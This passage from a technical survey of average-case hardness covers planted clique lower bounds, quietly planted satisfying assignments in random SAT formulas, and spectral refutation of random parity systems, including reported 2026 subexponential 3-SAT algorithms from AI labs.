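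Barak and Steurer discussed whether higher-degree sum-of-squares proofs might refute the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that a simple semidefinite program already gives the best possible worst-case approximation for every constraint satisfaction problem. Aaronson reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had proved the conjecture, so unless P = NP, no fixed degree can do better than this program in the worst case. This does not settle what higher degrees can do on random instances.

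The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns refutation, and detection can be easier. Wein points to problems where sum-of-squares underperforms at detection for this reason, although for planted clique the apparent thresholds for the two tasks coincide. The theorem does rule out the obvious way to use sum-of-squares for detection, which is to compare the best provable bound with k. It also rules out some ways of using sum-of-squares for recovery. Barak and colleagues note that a planted graph has a pseudo-expectation of the same size built only from its random part, which contains no information about the real clique.

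Wein also warns that a lower bound applies only to one way of writing the constraints. Barak and colleagues require the clique size s to equal k only on average (Ẽs = k). If a proof may also use multiples of the equation s = k, more proofs are available, so the lower bound needs a separate argument.

Sum-of-squares lower bounds do not rule out algebraic algorithms. For noiseless parity equations on three variables, pseudo-calibration produces the same pseudo-moments that Grigoriev constructed in 2001. These pseudo-moments satisfy the low-degree sum-of-squares constraints, so low-degree proofs cannot refute a random system of such equations, although Gaussian elimination quickly does.

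## Evidence from statistical queries, Markov chains and solution geometry

Low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares proofs can use every entry of the data. Researchers have also proved lower bounds for algorithms that use only averages over many samples, and for local search, which changes a candidate solution in small steps. For planted clique, some of these bounds apply only to cliques up to size √n, where fast algorithms start to work, but others also apply to much larger cliques.

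### Algorithms that use only averages

A statistical query algorithm chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1 and, instead of samples, receives an estimate of the average of h over the distribution that produces them. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) allows an error of up to the larger of 1/t and √(p(1 − p)/t), where p is the true average. This is roughly the error from averaging h over t samples. Gradient descent, principal component analysis and most other standard methods can work from such estimates. Gaussian elimination was the only algorithm Feldman and colleagues knew of that provably cannot.

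An ordinary planted clique instance doesn't fit the statistical query model because it is a single graph. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* that if the whole graph counted as one sample, a single query would be enough for detection. The query would be a function h that equals 1 if the graph contains a k-clique and 0 otherwise, which is allowed because the model doesn't limit the time it takes to compute h.

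Feldman and colleagues therefore used a bipartite graph, which has n vertices on each side and edges only between the sides. Each vertex on the left is one sample, a row of n bits that lists its neighbours on the right. The planted set S contains k vertices on the right. Each row consists of n coin flips, except that with probability k/n the bits in S are all set to 1. About k vertices on the left are therefore joined to all of S. This version is at least as hard as the ordinary one.

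To prove a lower bound, suppose that every query gets the null average as its answer whenever the permitted error allows it. A query then rules out a set S only if the average of h under S differs from the null average by more than that error. The difference equals E_Q[h · (L_S − 1)], where L_S is the likelihood ratio of one row. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, one query can rule out a whole group of sets only if the functions L_S − 1 in the group are noticeably correlated on average. For two sets S and T, the correlation is

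E_Q[(L_S − 1)(L_T − 1)] = (k/n)² · (2^|S ∩ T| − 1).

This is zero if S and T are disjoint, as two random sets usually are when k is well below √n. If n = 10^12 and k = 10,000, one query with the precision of n samples can rule out a group of sets only if those sets share about a dozen vertices with each other. Such a group makes up less than one in 10^44 of all candidates, so the algorithm needs at least 10^44 queries.

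For k ≤ n^(1/2−δ), Feldman and colleagues proved that n^(Ω(log n)) queries are necessary even with the precision of n^(1+δ) samples, which is more than the n rows a graph provides. With the precision of about n²/k² samples, n queries are enough. Each query estimates how often one vertex on the right has an edge. This frequency is 1/2 + k/(2n) for members of S and 1/2 for the others. A graph with n rows gives the required precision once k is of order √n, so statistical queries have the same apparent threshold as other fast methods.

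The bound has two weaknesses. Each query depends on only one row, while an ordinary algorithm can compare rows. The bound also depends on how the graph is split into samples, and Brennan and colleagues describe the usual choices as often ad hoc. They propose using m graphs that all contain the same planted clique and have edge probability p^(1/m) elsewhere. Keeping only the edges that appear in all m graphs gives an ordinary planted clique instance with edge probability p. For p somewhat above 1/2, a fast procedure also converts an ordinary instance into m such graphs, and the statistical query bound holds for this version too.

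### A local search that fails on easy cliques

Papers on planted clique often cite a 1992 result by Jerrum as the first evidence that small planted cliques are hard to find. Jerrum studied the Metropolis process, a random walk from clique to clique. Each step picks a random vertex, adds it if it is adjacent to every member of the current clique, and removes it with probability e^(−β) if it is already a member. A larger β therefore favours larger cliques. Jerrum proved that when the planted clique has k = n^α vertices with α < 1/2, there is a starting clique from which the process takes more than polynomial time to reach a clique of (1 + ε) log₂ n vertices, for any constant ε > 0.

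Jerrum left open whether the Metropolis process works for planted cliques larger than √n, and wrote that a failure there would be "a severe indictment of the Metropolis process". Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022) proved in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* that it fails for planted cliques of size n^α for every α < 1. From some starting cliques, it needs time n^(Ω(log n)) just to reach a clique with γ log₂ n planted vertices, for any constant γ > 0.

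The process changes one vertex at a time, so on its way to the planted clique it must pass through cliques with every intermediate number of planted vertices. These are rare. Among cliques of q vertices, the average number with r planted vertices, divided by the average number with none, is about

C(q, r) · (k/n)^r · 2^(r(r−1)/2).

The factor (k/n)^r is small because few vertices are planted. The last factor grows with r because the planted vertices are already joined to each other, but it makes up for the small factor only when r is large. With n = 10^12 and k = 10^8, which is 100 times √n, the 40-vertex cliques with no planted vertices outnumber those with 12 planted vertices by more than 10^18 to one. Changing β doesn't help, because cliques of the same size have the same weight. Chen and colleagues used this to show that simulated tempering, which varies β during the run, also fails.

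At n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the corresponding ratio for 20-vertex cliques never exceeds about 740 to one, so experiments on graphs of manageable size can be misleading. Angelini, Fachin and de Feo predicted from simulations that the process fails up to about k = n^0.91, and that a variant with different weights works whenever α > 1/2. However, both the process and the variant fail for every α < 1 when started from a bad clique.

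A bad starting clique could be hard to find, so Jerrum also asked about starting from the empty clique, the natural choice. Chen and colleagues proved that the process also fails from the empty clique if β is much smaller than log n. It fails too if β is much larger than log n, in which case it almost never removes a vertex and becomes a greedy search.

For k = n^0.9, taking the k vertices with the most neighbours finds the clique. The Metropolis process fails above √n as well as below it, so its failure below √n is weak evidence that the problem becomes hard there. A lower bound for a class of algorithms helps to locate a threshold only if some algorithm in the class succeeds on the other side. Statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomials both include algorithms that do.

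Not all local methods fail this way. In 2025, Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu used gradient descent to find planted cliques. In tensor principal component analysis, simple local methods do worse than spectral ones, but *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (2026) presents Markov chains that close this gap.

### Overlaps that dense subgraphs avoid

The overlap gap property is a geometric explanation for some failures of local search. A planted problem has this property when every near-optimal solution is either close to the hidden one or far from it, with none in between.

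In *The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem*, Gamarnik and Zadik (2019) studied this property for dense subgraphs. For K at least k, let d(z) be the largest number of edges inside any set of K vertices that contains exactly z planted vertices. As z grows from zero, the planted vertices add about z²/4 edges, because all of their pairs are joined instead of half. But fewer sets contain exactly z planted vertices, and the maximum over fewer sets tends to be smaller. This loss is roughly proportional to z, so it outweighs the gain at first, and d(z) falls before it rises.

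Gamarnik and Zadik derive an upper bound on d(z), which they expect to be nearly exact. For n = 10,000,000 and K = k = 700, the bound is about 152,000 edges at z = 0, drops by about 150 edges at z = 30, and returns to its starting level near z = 60. If the bound is accurate enough, the densest sets with no clique vertices have more edges than any set with about 30 clique vertices. In general, the overlaps that no sufficiently dense set has lie between two constant multiples of √(K/log(n/K)).

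A search that swaps one vertex at a time changes the overlap by at most one, so it can't skip the missing values and has to pass through sets with fewer edges. Suppose a Markov chain gives each set a weight of e^(β · edges), with β at least a suitable power of log n. Gamarnik and Zadik showed that, where the gap exists, the chain needs time e^(Ω(βK/log(n/K))) to cross it from some starting sets with low overlap.

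They proved that the gap exists when k ≤ K and K is at most about n^0.0917, and they conjectured the rest of the picture from their upper bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it looks like this:

| Clique size | Smaller K | Larger K |
|---|---|---|
| k below √n | Gap while K < k² | No gap, but the densest sets miss the clique |
| k above √n | Gap while K < n²/k² | No gap, and the densest sets contain the clique |

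The change at √n appears only when K is allowed to exceed k. With the more natural choice K = k, the gap should last until k reaches n^(2/3), where k = n²/k². *Densest Subgraphs of a Dense Erdös-Rényi Graph. Asymptotics, Landscape and Universality* (2022) later proved that the gap exists for K = k up to this order. For n = 10^12, the gap at K = k extends to cliques of about 10^8 vertices, while spectral methods work from about 10^6. For k = 10^7, the gap should disappear once K exceeds n²/k², or about 10^10. Gamarnik and Zadik believe that local search would work down to √n with a suitable K, but they left this open.

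An overlap gap can also occur in an easy problem. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) proves that finding a shortest path in a random graph has the property, although low-degree polynomials can solve the problem in sparse random graphs. Before this, the only known easy problem with an overlap gap was k-XOR, which Gaussian elimination solves. So although an overlap gap can be used to prove that particular local methods fail, it is much weaker evidence about algorithms in general.

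### Links between the frameworks

Several of these bounds measure the same thing in different ways. For two independently drawn hidden solutions u and v, let c(u, v) be the correlation of L_u − 1 and L_v − 1 for one sample, as in the biclique calculation. With m samples, the average of (1 + c(u, v))^m over all pairs is the mean square of the full likelihood ratio under the null, which is the quantity used to derive the statistical threshold for planted clique.

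Statistical query bounds limit the average size of c over every sufficiently large group of pairs. The low-degree advantage depends on averages of powers of c, after each likelihood ratio has lost its high-degree part. If the average of a high power of |c| is small, c can't be large on many pairs. Brennan and colleagues used this connection to prove a near-equivalence. If a statistical query algorithm succeeds with fewer than about 2^(k/2) queries at the precision of m samples, then some polynomial of degree at most k² succeeds on about 4mk samples. Conversely, if a polynomial of degree k succeeds, their method for proving statistical query bounds can't rule out algorithms with more than roughly 2^(O(k)) queries.

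The main condition is that no purely high-degree function of a few samples distinguishes the planted distribution from the null. Ordinary planted clique violates it, since one graph is enough in principle to detect the clique. When a few samples are not enough for detection, adding a little noise usually makes the condition hold.

Bandeira, El Alaoui and colleagues (2022), in *The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics*, connected low-degree bounds to a geometric criterion from statistical physics. For pairs of possible signals u and v, they average the product of the likelihood ratios L_u and L_v under the null, leaving out the fraction of about e^(−D) of pairs with the largest overlap. The problem counts as hard if this average stays bounded. They leave out the high-overlap pairs because a solver would need about e^D random guesses to find a signal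 that overlaps this much with the hidden one.

Suppose the data are λu plus independent Gaussian noise. The average of L_u · L_v is then e^(λ²s), where s is the overlap (inner product) of u and v. Limiting the degree to D cuts off the power series of this exponential after the D-th power. This barely changes the value when the overlap is small but removes most of it when the overlap is large, so it has nearly the same effect as leaving out pairs with large overlap. The two criteria agree for these models up to logarithmic factors in D and a small change in λ. For models with a sparse planted structure, including planted clique, Bandeira and colleagues proved only that hardness under the geometric criterion implies low-degree hardness. They also give other models where the geometric criterion predicts the wrong threshold.

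For Gaussian models with a finite, symmetric set of possible signals, they also proved that low-degree hardness up to degree D makes local Markov chains slow. If a chain's temperature suits the signal strength and its moves are small enough, there is a starting point from which it needs e^(Ω(D)) steps to get close to the signal. This slowness follows from the low-degree bound, so it is not additional evidence of hardness.

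*An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (Chen, Misiakiewicz and colleagues, 2025) modifies the criterion to leave out whichever small fraction of pairs makes the remaining average smallest, subject to a symmetry condition. The modified criterion is equivalent to statistical query hardness, provided that detection is impossible with very few samples and a correlation condition holds. The paper verifies the correlation condition for Gaussian models, sparse planted models and several others. For models that tolerate noise, low-degree hardness is equivalent to both the modified criterion and statistical query hardness.

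### How independent the evidence is

When these conditions hold, the statistical query, low-degree and Franz–Parisi bounds are effectively one piece of evidence. Proving a second of these bounds checks the calculation but rules out few new approaches. For planted clique the connection is looser, because the statistical query bound concerns a version with many samples. The sum-of-squares bound shares a calculation with the low-degree bound. The Metropolis result gives almost no information about where the threshold is, and the overlap gap suggests a threshold at √n only for a suitable choice of K.

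These methods can also all be wrong about the same problem. Gaussian elimination solves noiseless parity equations efficiently, but statistical query algorithms fail on them and their solutions have an overlap gap. Both methods therefore wrongly predict that the problem is hard, as do low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares proofs. So the agreement of all these methods on planted clique does not rule out an algebraic algorithm for it.

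## Hiding a satisfying assignment in a random formula

The parity equations on which so many lower-bound methods give misleading results also arise when someone tries to hide a solution in a logical formula without leaving clues. The usual test case is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one literal must be true. The clause "x₁ or not x₅ or x₈" fails only when x₁ is false, x₅ is true and x₈ is false.

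Under the null distribution, each clause contains three random variables, each negated independently with probability 1/2. Such a formula almost never has a satisfying assignment with noticeably more than about 4.25 clauses per variable. The obvious way to plant one is to choose an assignment first, generate clauses the same way, and discard any that the assignment violates.

People who test SAT solvers want formulas with a hidden satisfying assignment. As Achlioptas, Jia and Moore explain in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, many solvers can find a solution but can't prove that none exists. When such a solver fails on a random formula, the tester doesn't know whether the formula had a solution.

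### What a majority vote reveals

A clause on three variables has eight possible sign patterns, and the hidden assignment violates only the one that makes all three literals false. Of the other seven, three have one true literal, three have two and one has three, so any given literal is true in four of the seven. A variable that is true in the hidden assignment therefore appears without a negation 4 times in 7, and a false one appears with a negation equally often. We can guess each variable's value by counting whether it appears more often with or without a negation.

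At 4.25 clauses per variable, each variable occurs about 13 times, and the vote gets about 70% of the variables right. For the vote to get every variable right, each has to occur about 98 ln n times. With n = 10,000, that is about 900 occurrences per variable, or three million clauses.

Detection takes far fewer clauses. Two occurrences of the same variable have the same sign with probability 25/49 in a planted formula and 1/2 in a random one. With 10,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, there are about 45,000 such pairs of occurrences. Planting adds about 460 same-sign pairs, which is more than four standard deviations.

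The bias also helps solvers that don't count signs. Achlioptas and colleagues calculated how many satisfying assignments agree with the hidden one on a fraction α of the variables. For 3-SAT, the average number is roughly the n-th power of

1/(α^α (1 − α)^(1−α)) · (1 − (1 − α³)/7)^(m/n).

The first factor reflects the number of assignments with this overlap and is largest at α = 1/2. The second is the chance that such an assignment satisfies all the clauses, which grows with α. At 4.25 clauses per variable, the product is largest at about α = 0.76. A local search starts near α = 1/2, where the second factor biases it towards the hidden assignment.

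### Cancelling the clues

Achlioptas and colleagues cancel this pull by hiding an assignment together with its opposite, in which every variable has the other value. They discard the clauses that either one violates, so each remaining clause has at least one true and one false literal. This leaves six sign patterns, and each literal is true in three of them.

For 3-SAT with up to 3.5 clauses per variable, the average number of satisfying assignments is then largest at an overlap of exactly one half. These formulas were much harder for four solvers than formulas with one hidden assignment, and about as hard as random formulas of the same size and density. Achlioptas and colleagues also analysed a simple method that makes a random literal true, satisfies any clause with only one literal left, and repeats. It works up to 8/3 (about 2.667) clauses per variable on random formulas and those with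 a hidden pair, and up to 2.679 on those with a single hidden assignment.

The formula still contains information about the hidden pair, because two literals in the same clause have opposite truth values two thirds of the time. Each pair of literals is therefore evidence about whether two variables are equal, much as an edge in community detection is evidence that two vertices belong to the same community. Flaxman's 2003 algorithm uses such correlations to find the assignment from a number of clauses proportional to n, up to a logarithmic factor. The experiments tested general-purpose solvers, which don't use these correlations.

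To remove the correlation between pairs as well, we can keep only clauses with an odd number of true literals.

| Clauses kept | Sign patterns | A given literal is true | Two given literals have the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (null distribution) | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one true literal | 7 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| At least one true and one false literal | 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| An odd number of true literals | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

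In the last row, any two literals in a clause behave like independent coin flips. But each clause fixes the parity of its three variables, so Gaussian elimination finds the assignment once there are about n log n clauses, which is enough to determine every variable.

In planted 3-SAT, if the truth values of any two literals in a clause are distributed like independent fair coin flips under the planted assignment, then every clause must have an odd number of true literals. Under this condition, each pattern with an odd number of true literals has probability 1/8 + c, and each pattern with an even number has probability 1/8 − c, for some number c. The planted assignment satisfies every clause, so the pattern with no true literals has probability 0. Since zero is even, c = 1/8, and every other even pattern also has probability 0.

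Four literals per clause allow more freedom in choosing the distribution. Suppose a clause has one, two, three or four true literals with probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and all patterns with the same number of true literals are equally likely. Then the hidden assignment satisfies every clause, and single literals and pairs show no bias. All 15 permitted patterns occur, so no parity equation holds for every clause, and plain Gaussian elimination does not apply. Only triples still give information about the assignment, because any three literals in a clause include an odd number of true ones with probability 5/8 instead of 1/2.

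### How many clauses a fast algorithm needs

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, measure how well a planting hides its solution by its distribution complexity r. Let Q(y) be the probability that the literals of a clause have the truth values y = (y₁, …, y_k) under the hidden assignment, with each value written as +1 or −1. Then r is the size of the smallest nonempty set S of positions for which

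Σ Q(y) · ∏_{i in S} y_i ≠ 0, summed over all y.

So any r − 1 literals in a clause look like independent coin flips, but some group of r literals does not. The three plantings in the table have r = 1, 2 and 3, and the 4-SAT example has r = 3. For larger k, satisfiable k-SAT formulas with r up to k − 1 are easy to generate, and parity constraints give r = k.

When r is at least 2, the algorithm in *Subsampled Power Iteration* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2014) finds the hidden assignment from about n^(r/2) log n clauses, in time proportional to the number of clauses.

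The exponent comes from overlapping clauses. In the 4-SAT example, each triple of literals gives a parity equation that is right with probability 5/8. If two equations share two variables, adding them cancels the shared variables and leaves a guess about whether the other two are equal. Each guess is right with probability only 17/32, but many together are informative, and linking all the variables takes at least about n of them. Among m clauses, of order m²/n² pairs overlap in this way, and this number reaches n when m is about n^(3/2). In general, the equations have to share r − 1 variables, so there are of order m²/n^(r−1) such pairs and m has to be about n^(r/2).

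The algorithm gives each literal a random score, uses the clauses to compute a score for each group of r − 1 literals, and uses other clauses to turn these back into scores for single literals, all without listing the pairs. After about log n rounds the scores align with the hidden assignment, and a majority vote over further rounds corrects the remaining errors. Each step uses a fresh random portion of the clauses so earlier steps don't distort later ones. This matters when r is odd. For r = 3, the matrix has many more columns than rows, and its leading singular vector reveals the assignment only once there are about n^(5/3) clauses.

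With unlimited time, a solver needs only about n log n clauses, because with that many, the hidden assignment is the only one that fits. For n = 10,000 and r = 3, that is on the order of 100,000 clauses, compared with a million for n^(3/2). The gap widens quickly as r grows.

Feldman and colleagues also proved a lower bound for statistical query algorithms. With ordinary queries, a polynomial-time algorithm needs the precision of about n^r samples, far more than the n^(r/2) clauses their own algorithm uses, so this bound alone overestimates the number of clauses needed. If each query can return one of many possible values for a fresh random clause, instead of just yes or no, then n^(r/2) queries are necessary and sufficient up to logarithmic factors, which matches the algorithm.

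Feldman and colleagues conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm needs about n^(r/2) clauses for detection if a fixed fraction of the clauses are completely random. The random clauses prevent Gaussian elimination from working. An earlier version of the conjecture relied on a condition on Q instead, but Applebaum and Lovett disproved it by fixing some of the variables and then using elimination. However, the hidden assignment violates one in 2^k of the random clauses, so it no longer satisfies the whole formula.

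Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues extended this kind of planting to several solutions at once in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (June 2026). They choose the signs in each clause using an error-correcting code of length k with 2^t codewords, any two of which differ in at least r places. This allows up to 2^t − 1 solutions with any chosen pattern of differences between them, while any r − 1 signs in a clause remain uniformly random. For example, a standard code with k = 7 allows seven solutions and keeps any three signs uniform. A US defence research programme has used these formulas to test solvers, and Ahmadi and colleagues report that the formulas were among the hardest in the project. The proof of hardness covers only statistical query algorithms, and without noise these formulas too are vulnerable to methods based on Gaussian elimination.

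### Planting that changes almost nothing

In all these examples, the planting is quiet only for certain algorithms. With enough clauses, a solver with unlimited time can tell a planted formula from a random one by checking whether the formula has a solution. In some problems, planting can be quiet in a stronger, statistical sense.

Graph colouring is the standard example. The maker gives each of n vertices one of q colours at random, then adds random edges between vertices of different colours. As with planted cliques, this multiplies a graph's probability by a factor proportional to its number of solutions Z, though for colouring this is exact only if the colours are equally common. Planting therefore changes little if Z is close to its average on most random graphs.

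Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions*, used planting to study what surrounds a typical colouring of a random graph. A random colouring of a given random graph is very hard to analyse, but planting produces the graph and the colouring together, which is much easier. Let Z be the number of colourings of the graph. The probability of a given pair under planting, divided by its probability when the graph is drawn first and then one of its colourings, is Z divided by its average. If Z is at least e^(−εn) times its average, an event with probability e^(−2εn) under planting has probability at most e^(−εn) for a random colouring of such a graph. For a large number of colours q, they proved that the set of colourings breaks up into exponentially many distant clusters when the average degree passes about q ln q. The known polynomial-time algorithms also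 stop working there, although colourings exist up to about 2q ln q.

In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009), Krzakala and Zdeborová used methods from statistical physics and found that the equivalence extends up to the condensation threshold, with planted and random graphs sharing all their typical properties. Below this threshold, the cluster around the planted colouring is one of exponentially many similar clusters, while above it, the planted cluster contains more colourings than all the others together. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan rigorously proved the equivalence for average degrees up to 3.83 for three colours and 7.81 for four. These values are somewhat below the condensation threshold, but the difference vanishes as the number of colours q grows.

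The two distributions differ even though they share all typical properties. With five colours and an average degree of 12, a random graph averages about 288 triangles and a planted one about 270, with a standard deviation of about 17. Counting triangles therefore distinguishes them better than guessing does. But the difference doesn't grow with n, so the test never becomes reliable. In the terms used earlier, weak detection is possible but detection is not.

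Above condensation, fast algorithms may still be unable to detect planting. For five colours, computing the average number of colourings shows that random graphs with average degree above 14.4 almost never have one. A planted graph always does, so unlimited computation can tell the two apart. But below an average degree of (q − 1)² = 16, belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each vertex's colour probabilities from those of its neighbours, ends up giving every colour the same probability. Krzakala and Zdeborová tried several of the best algorithms on planted graphs between the colourability threshold and this point, and none found a colouring in polynomial time. Above 16, belief propagation easily finds the planted colouring. With three colours there is no hard range, because belief propagation starts to work at the degree where the clusters form.

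Physicists use quiet planting to study glasses. In a model with many separate clusters, a simulation can take too long to reach a typical low-energy state. Planting provides such a state, so physicists can start the simulation there and measure, for example, how many vertices are stuck with one colour. Above the condensation threshold, the planted colouring acts as a crystal. Krzakala and Zdeborová simulated a graph with 500,000 vertices and an average degree of 20, and found that slow enough cooling reaches the planted colouring. With faster cooling, the system can fail to reach it and become a glass.

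Their equivalence requires a symmetry between the possible values of each variable. Colouring and some other problems have this symmetry, but random 3-SAT does not. A formula in which many variables have unbalanced signs has exponentially more satisfying assignments than a typical one, so planting produces such formulas more often. A majority vote detects this same imbalance in signs.

### Subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT

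Before October 2026, the fastest known algorithms for 3-SAT took about 1.307^n steps in the worst case. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0.

OpenAI's refutation, announced on 26 October, is a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of any k-SAT formula in subexponential time, 2^(o(n)). Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published the next day, gives a similar result, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo called the first version completely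 unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release.

Planted 3-SAT therefore can't require exponential time. As in the earlier argument about cliques and P = NP, a solver can build a solution one variable at a time, here in 2^(o(n)) steps. Adding noise doesn't restore exponential hardness, because the solver can keep a large constant number of clauses per variable and check whether some assignment violates at most a given number of them. That check can be written as a 3-SAT formula with only a constant factor more variables.

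The gap between n log n and n^(r/2) clauses remains, because it concerns only polynomial time. The result also makes no difference to formulas that anyone could write down. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The main version needs at least 2^(10^10) variables to do so, and a version in an appendix searches exhaustively whenever there are fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new clause from every dead end in the search. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

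## Proving that a random formula has no solution

Anyone who plants an assignment in a formula can prove that the formula is satisfiable by revealing the assignment. There is no similarly simple way to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. A random 3-SAT formula with ten clauses per variable almost certainly has no satisfying assignment, but this doesn't prove that any particular formula has none. Refutation algorithms try to find such a proof for the formula they are given.

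### What a refuter guarantees

As with cliques, a refuter for formulas may output "fail", but it must never output "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, require it to output "fail" on only a vanishing fraction of random formulas.

A δ-refuter proves that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − δ of the clauses. A random assignment satisfies on average 7/8 of the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, so no correct bound can be below 7/8. Strong refutation means proving a bound of 7/8 + o(1).

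A refuter also serves as a detector. It works no matter how the maker hid the satisfying assignment, because it outputs "fail" on all satisfiable formulas. If noise makes the hidden assignment violate a few clauses, a δ-refuter still works as long as the assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − δ of the clauses. So if there is even one way of planting that fast algorithms can't detect, no fast refuter exists.

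We know of no general way to turn a detector into a refuter. With 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, the sign-counting test from the previous section separates formulas with one hidden assignment from random ones by more than 40 standard deviations. But a "null" result shows only that the signs are balanced, which doesn't rule out a solution, because formulas with a hidden pair of opposite assignments have balanced signs too. No known fast algorithm refutes random formulas of this density.

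Hirahara and Shimizu show that a fast refuter for cliques of size n^(1/2−α), for some α > 0, exists if and only if some randomised algorithm can decide whether a graph has a clique of such a size, with a small error probability on every graph and polynomial average running time on random graphs. This algorithm may be slow on unusual graphs, where a detector may instead give a wrong answer.

### Feige's hypothesis

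In 2002 Uriel Feige proposed that for every small δ > 0 and every large enough constant Δ, no polynomial-time algorithm δ-refutes random 3-SAT formulas with Δn clauses. He used this hypothesis to derive limits on approximation algorithms for problems such as finding dense subgraphs (Kothari, Mori and colleagues, 2017, *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*). Others have since based results in cryptography and learning theory on similar assumptions.

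The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't contradict the hypothesis. They are complete solvers, so they can refute any unsatisfiable formula, but they take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this running time is consistent with a 1990 hypothesis that rules out 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for every ε > 0.

The new algorithms did disprove some stronger assumptions. Kothari and colleagues mention a hardness result for low-rank approximation that assumed refuting random 4-SAT takes 2^(Ω(n)) steps, and the new algorithms are faster than that.

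### Parity equations as a matrix

The best known refuters start with k-XOR. If we write each variable as +1 or −1, a 4-XOR equation fixes the product of four variables, x_p x_q x_r x_s = b, where b is also +1 or −1. Under the null distribution, the variables in each equation and the sign b are random. The advantage of an assignment is the fraction of equations it satisfies minus the fraction it violates. A refuter has to prove that every assignment has a small advantage.

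We arrange the equations in a matrix M whose rows and columns correspond to the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of variables. An equation's four variables split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, such as {i, j} and {k, l}, we add the equation's right-hand side b to the entry in row {i, j} and column {k, l} and to its mirror image, so each equation fills six entries.

Given an assignment x, let y be the vector whose entry for the pair {i, j} is x_i x_j. Then

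yᵀMy = 6 · Σ b · x_a x_b x_c x_d = 6m · (advantage of x),

where the sum runs over all m equations. The N entries of y are all +1 or −1, so its squared length is N, and yᵀMy is at most N times the largest eigenvalue λ of M. With d = 6m/N, the average number of filled entries per row, this gives

advantage of x ≤ λ/d.

The bound holds for every assignment and every system of equations, and a computer can find λ in polynomial time. If the signs are random, λ is roughly 2√d, so the bound is about 2/√d.

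For example, 100 variables form 4,950 pairs. With 82,500 equations, d is 100 and the bound is about 0.2, which proves that no assignment satisfies more than about 60% of the equations. The true maximum is at most about 52% for nearly all such systems. The eigenvalue bound is weaker because it covers all vectors of length √N, only a tiny fraction of which come from assignments.

The bound is useful once d is a large constant, which requires on the order of n² equations. The same method works for any even k with about n^(k/2) equations.

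### Larger matrices for fewer equations

The Kikuchi matrix lets a refuter use fewer equations but takes more time. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, and independently Hastings, introduced it in 2019, and its name comes from an approximation in statistical physics. Its rows and columns correspond to sets of ℓ variables instead of pairs. The entry for sets T and U is b if the variables in exactly one of the two sets are those of an equation with sign b. For k = 4 and ℓ = 2, this is the matrix M.

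The same calculation, with y_T equal to the product of the variables in T, again shows that the advantage is at most λ/d. A set T has an entry for an equation whenever it contains exactly two of the equation's four variables, so d is now about 6mℓ²/n² for large ℓ. The eigenvalue grows as well, because the matrix has about n^ℓ/ℓ! rows but still only m random signs. *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021) uses a standard inequality for sums of independent random matrices, which shows that λ is at most of order √(dℓ log n). Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the advantage is then of order

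√(ℓ/d) = n/√(6mℓ),

which is small once m is well above n²/ℓ. For general k, the method needs about n^(k/2)/ℓ^(k/2−1) equations and n^(O(ℓ)) steps.

With n = 10,000, the matrix indexed by pairs needs on the order of 100 million 4-XOR equations. Reducing that number to a tenth requires ℓ to be about 10, which gives the matrix nearly 3 × 10^33 rows.

The logarithm matters because ℓ is in the exponent of the running time. For 4-XOR, if each level needs ten times as many equations, a given system requires ten times the level, and n^10 steps become n^100. Schmidhuber and Hastings (2026) removed the logarithm for every k ≥ 3 in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR*. The logarithm came from rows with far more entries than average, since a row with q entries can produce an eigenvalue of √q almost by itself. They rescale each entry according to the number of entries in its row and column, plus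 the average number, to keep crowded and nearly empty rows from dominating. They also proved that statistics of degree O(ℓ) cannot detect or recover a planted assignment from fewer equations, up to a constant factor.

### From equations to clauses

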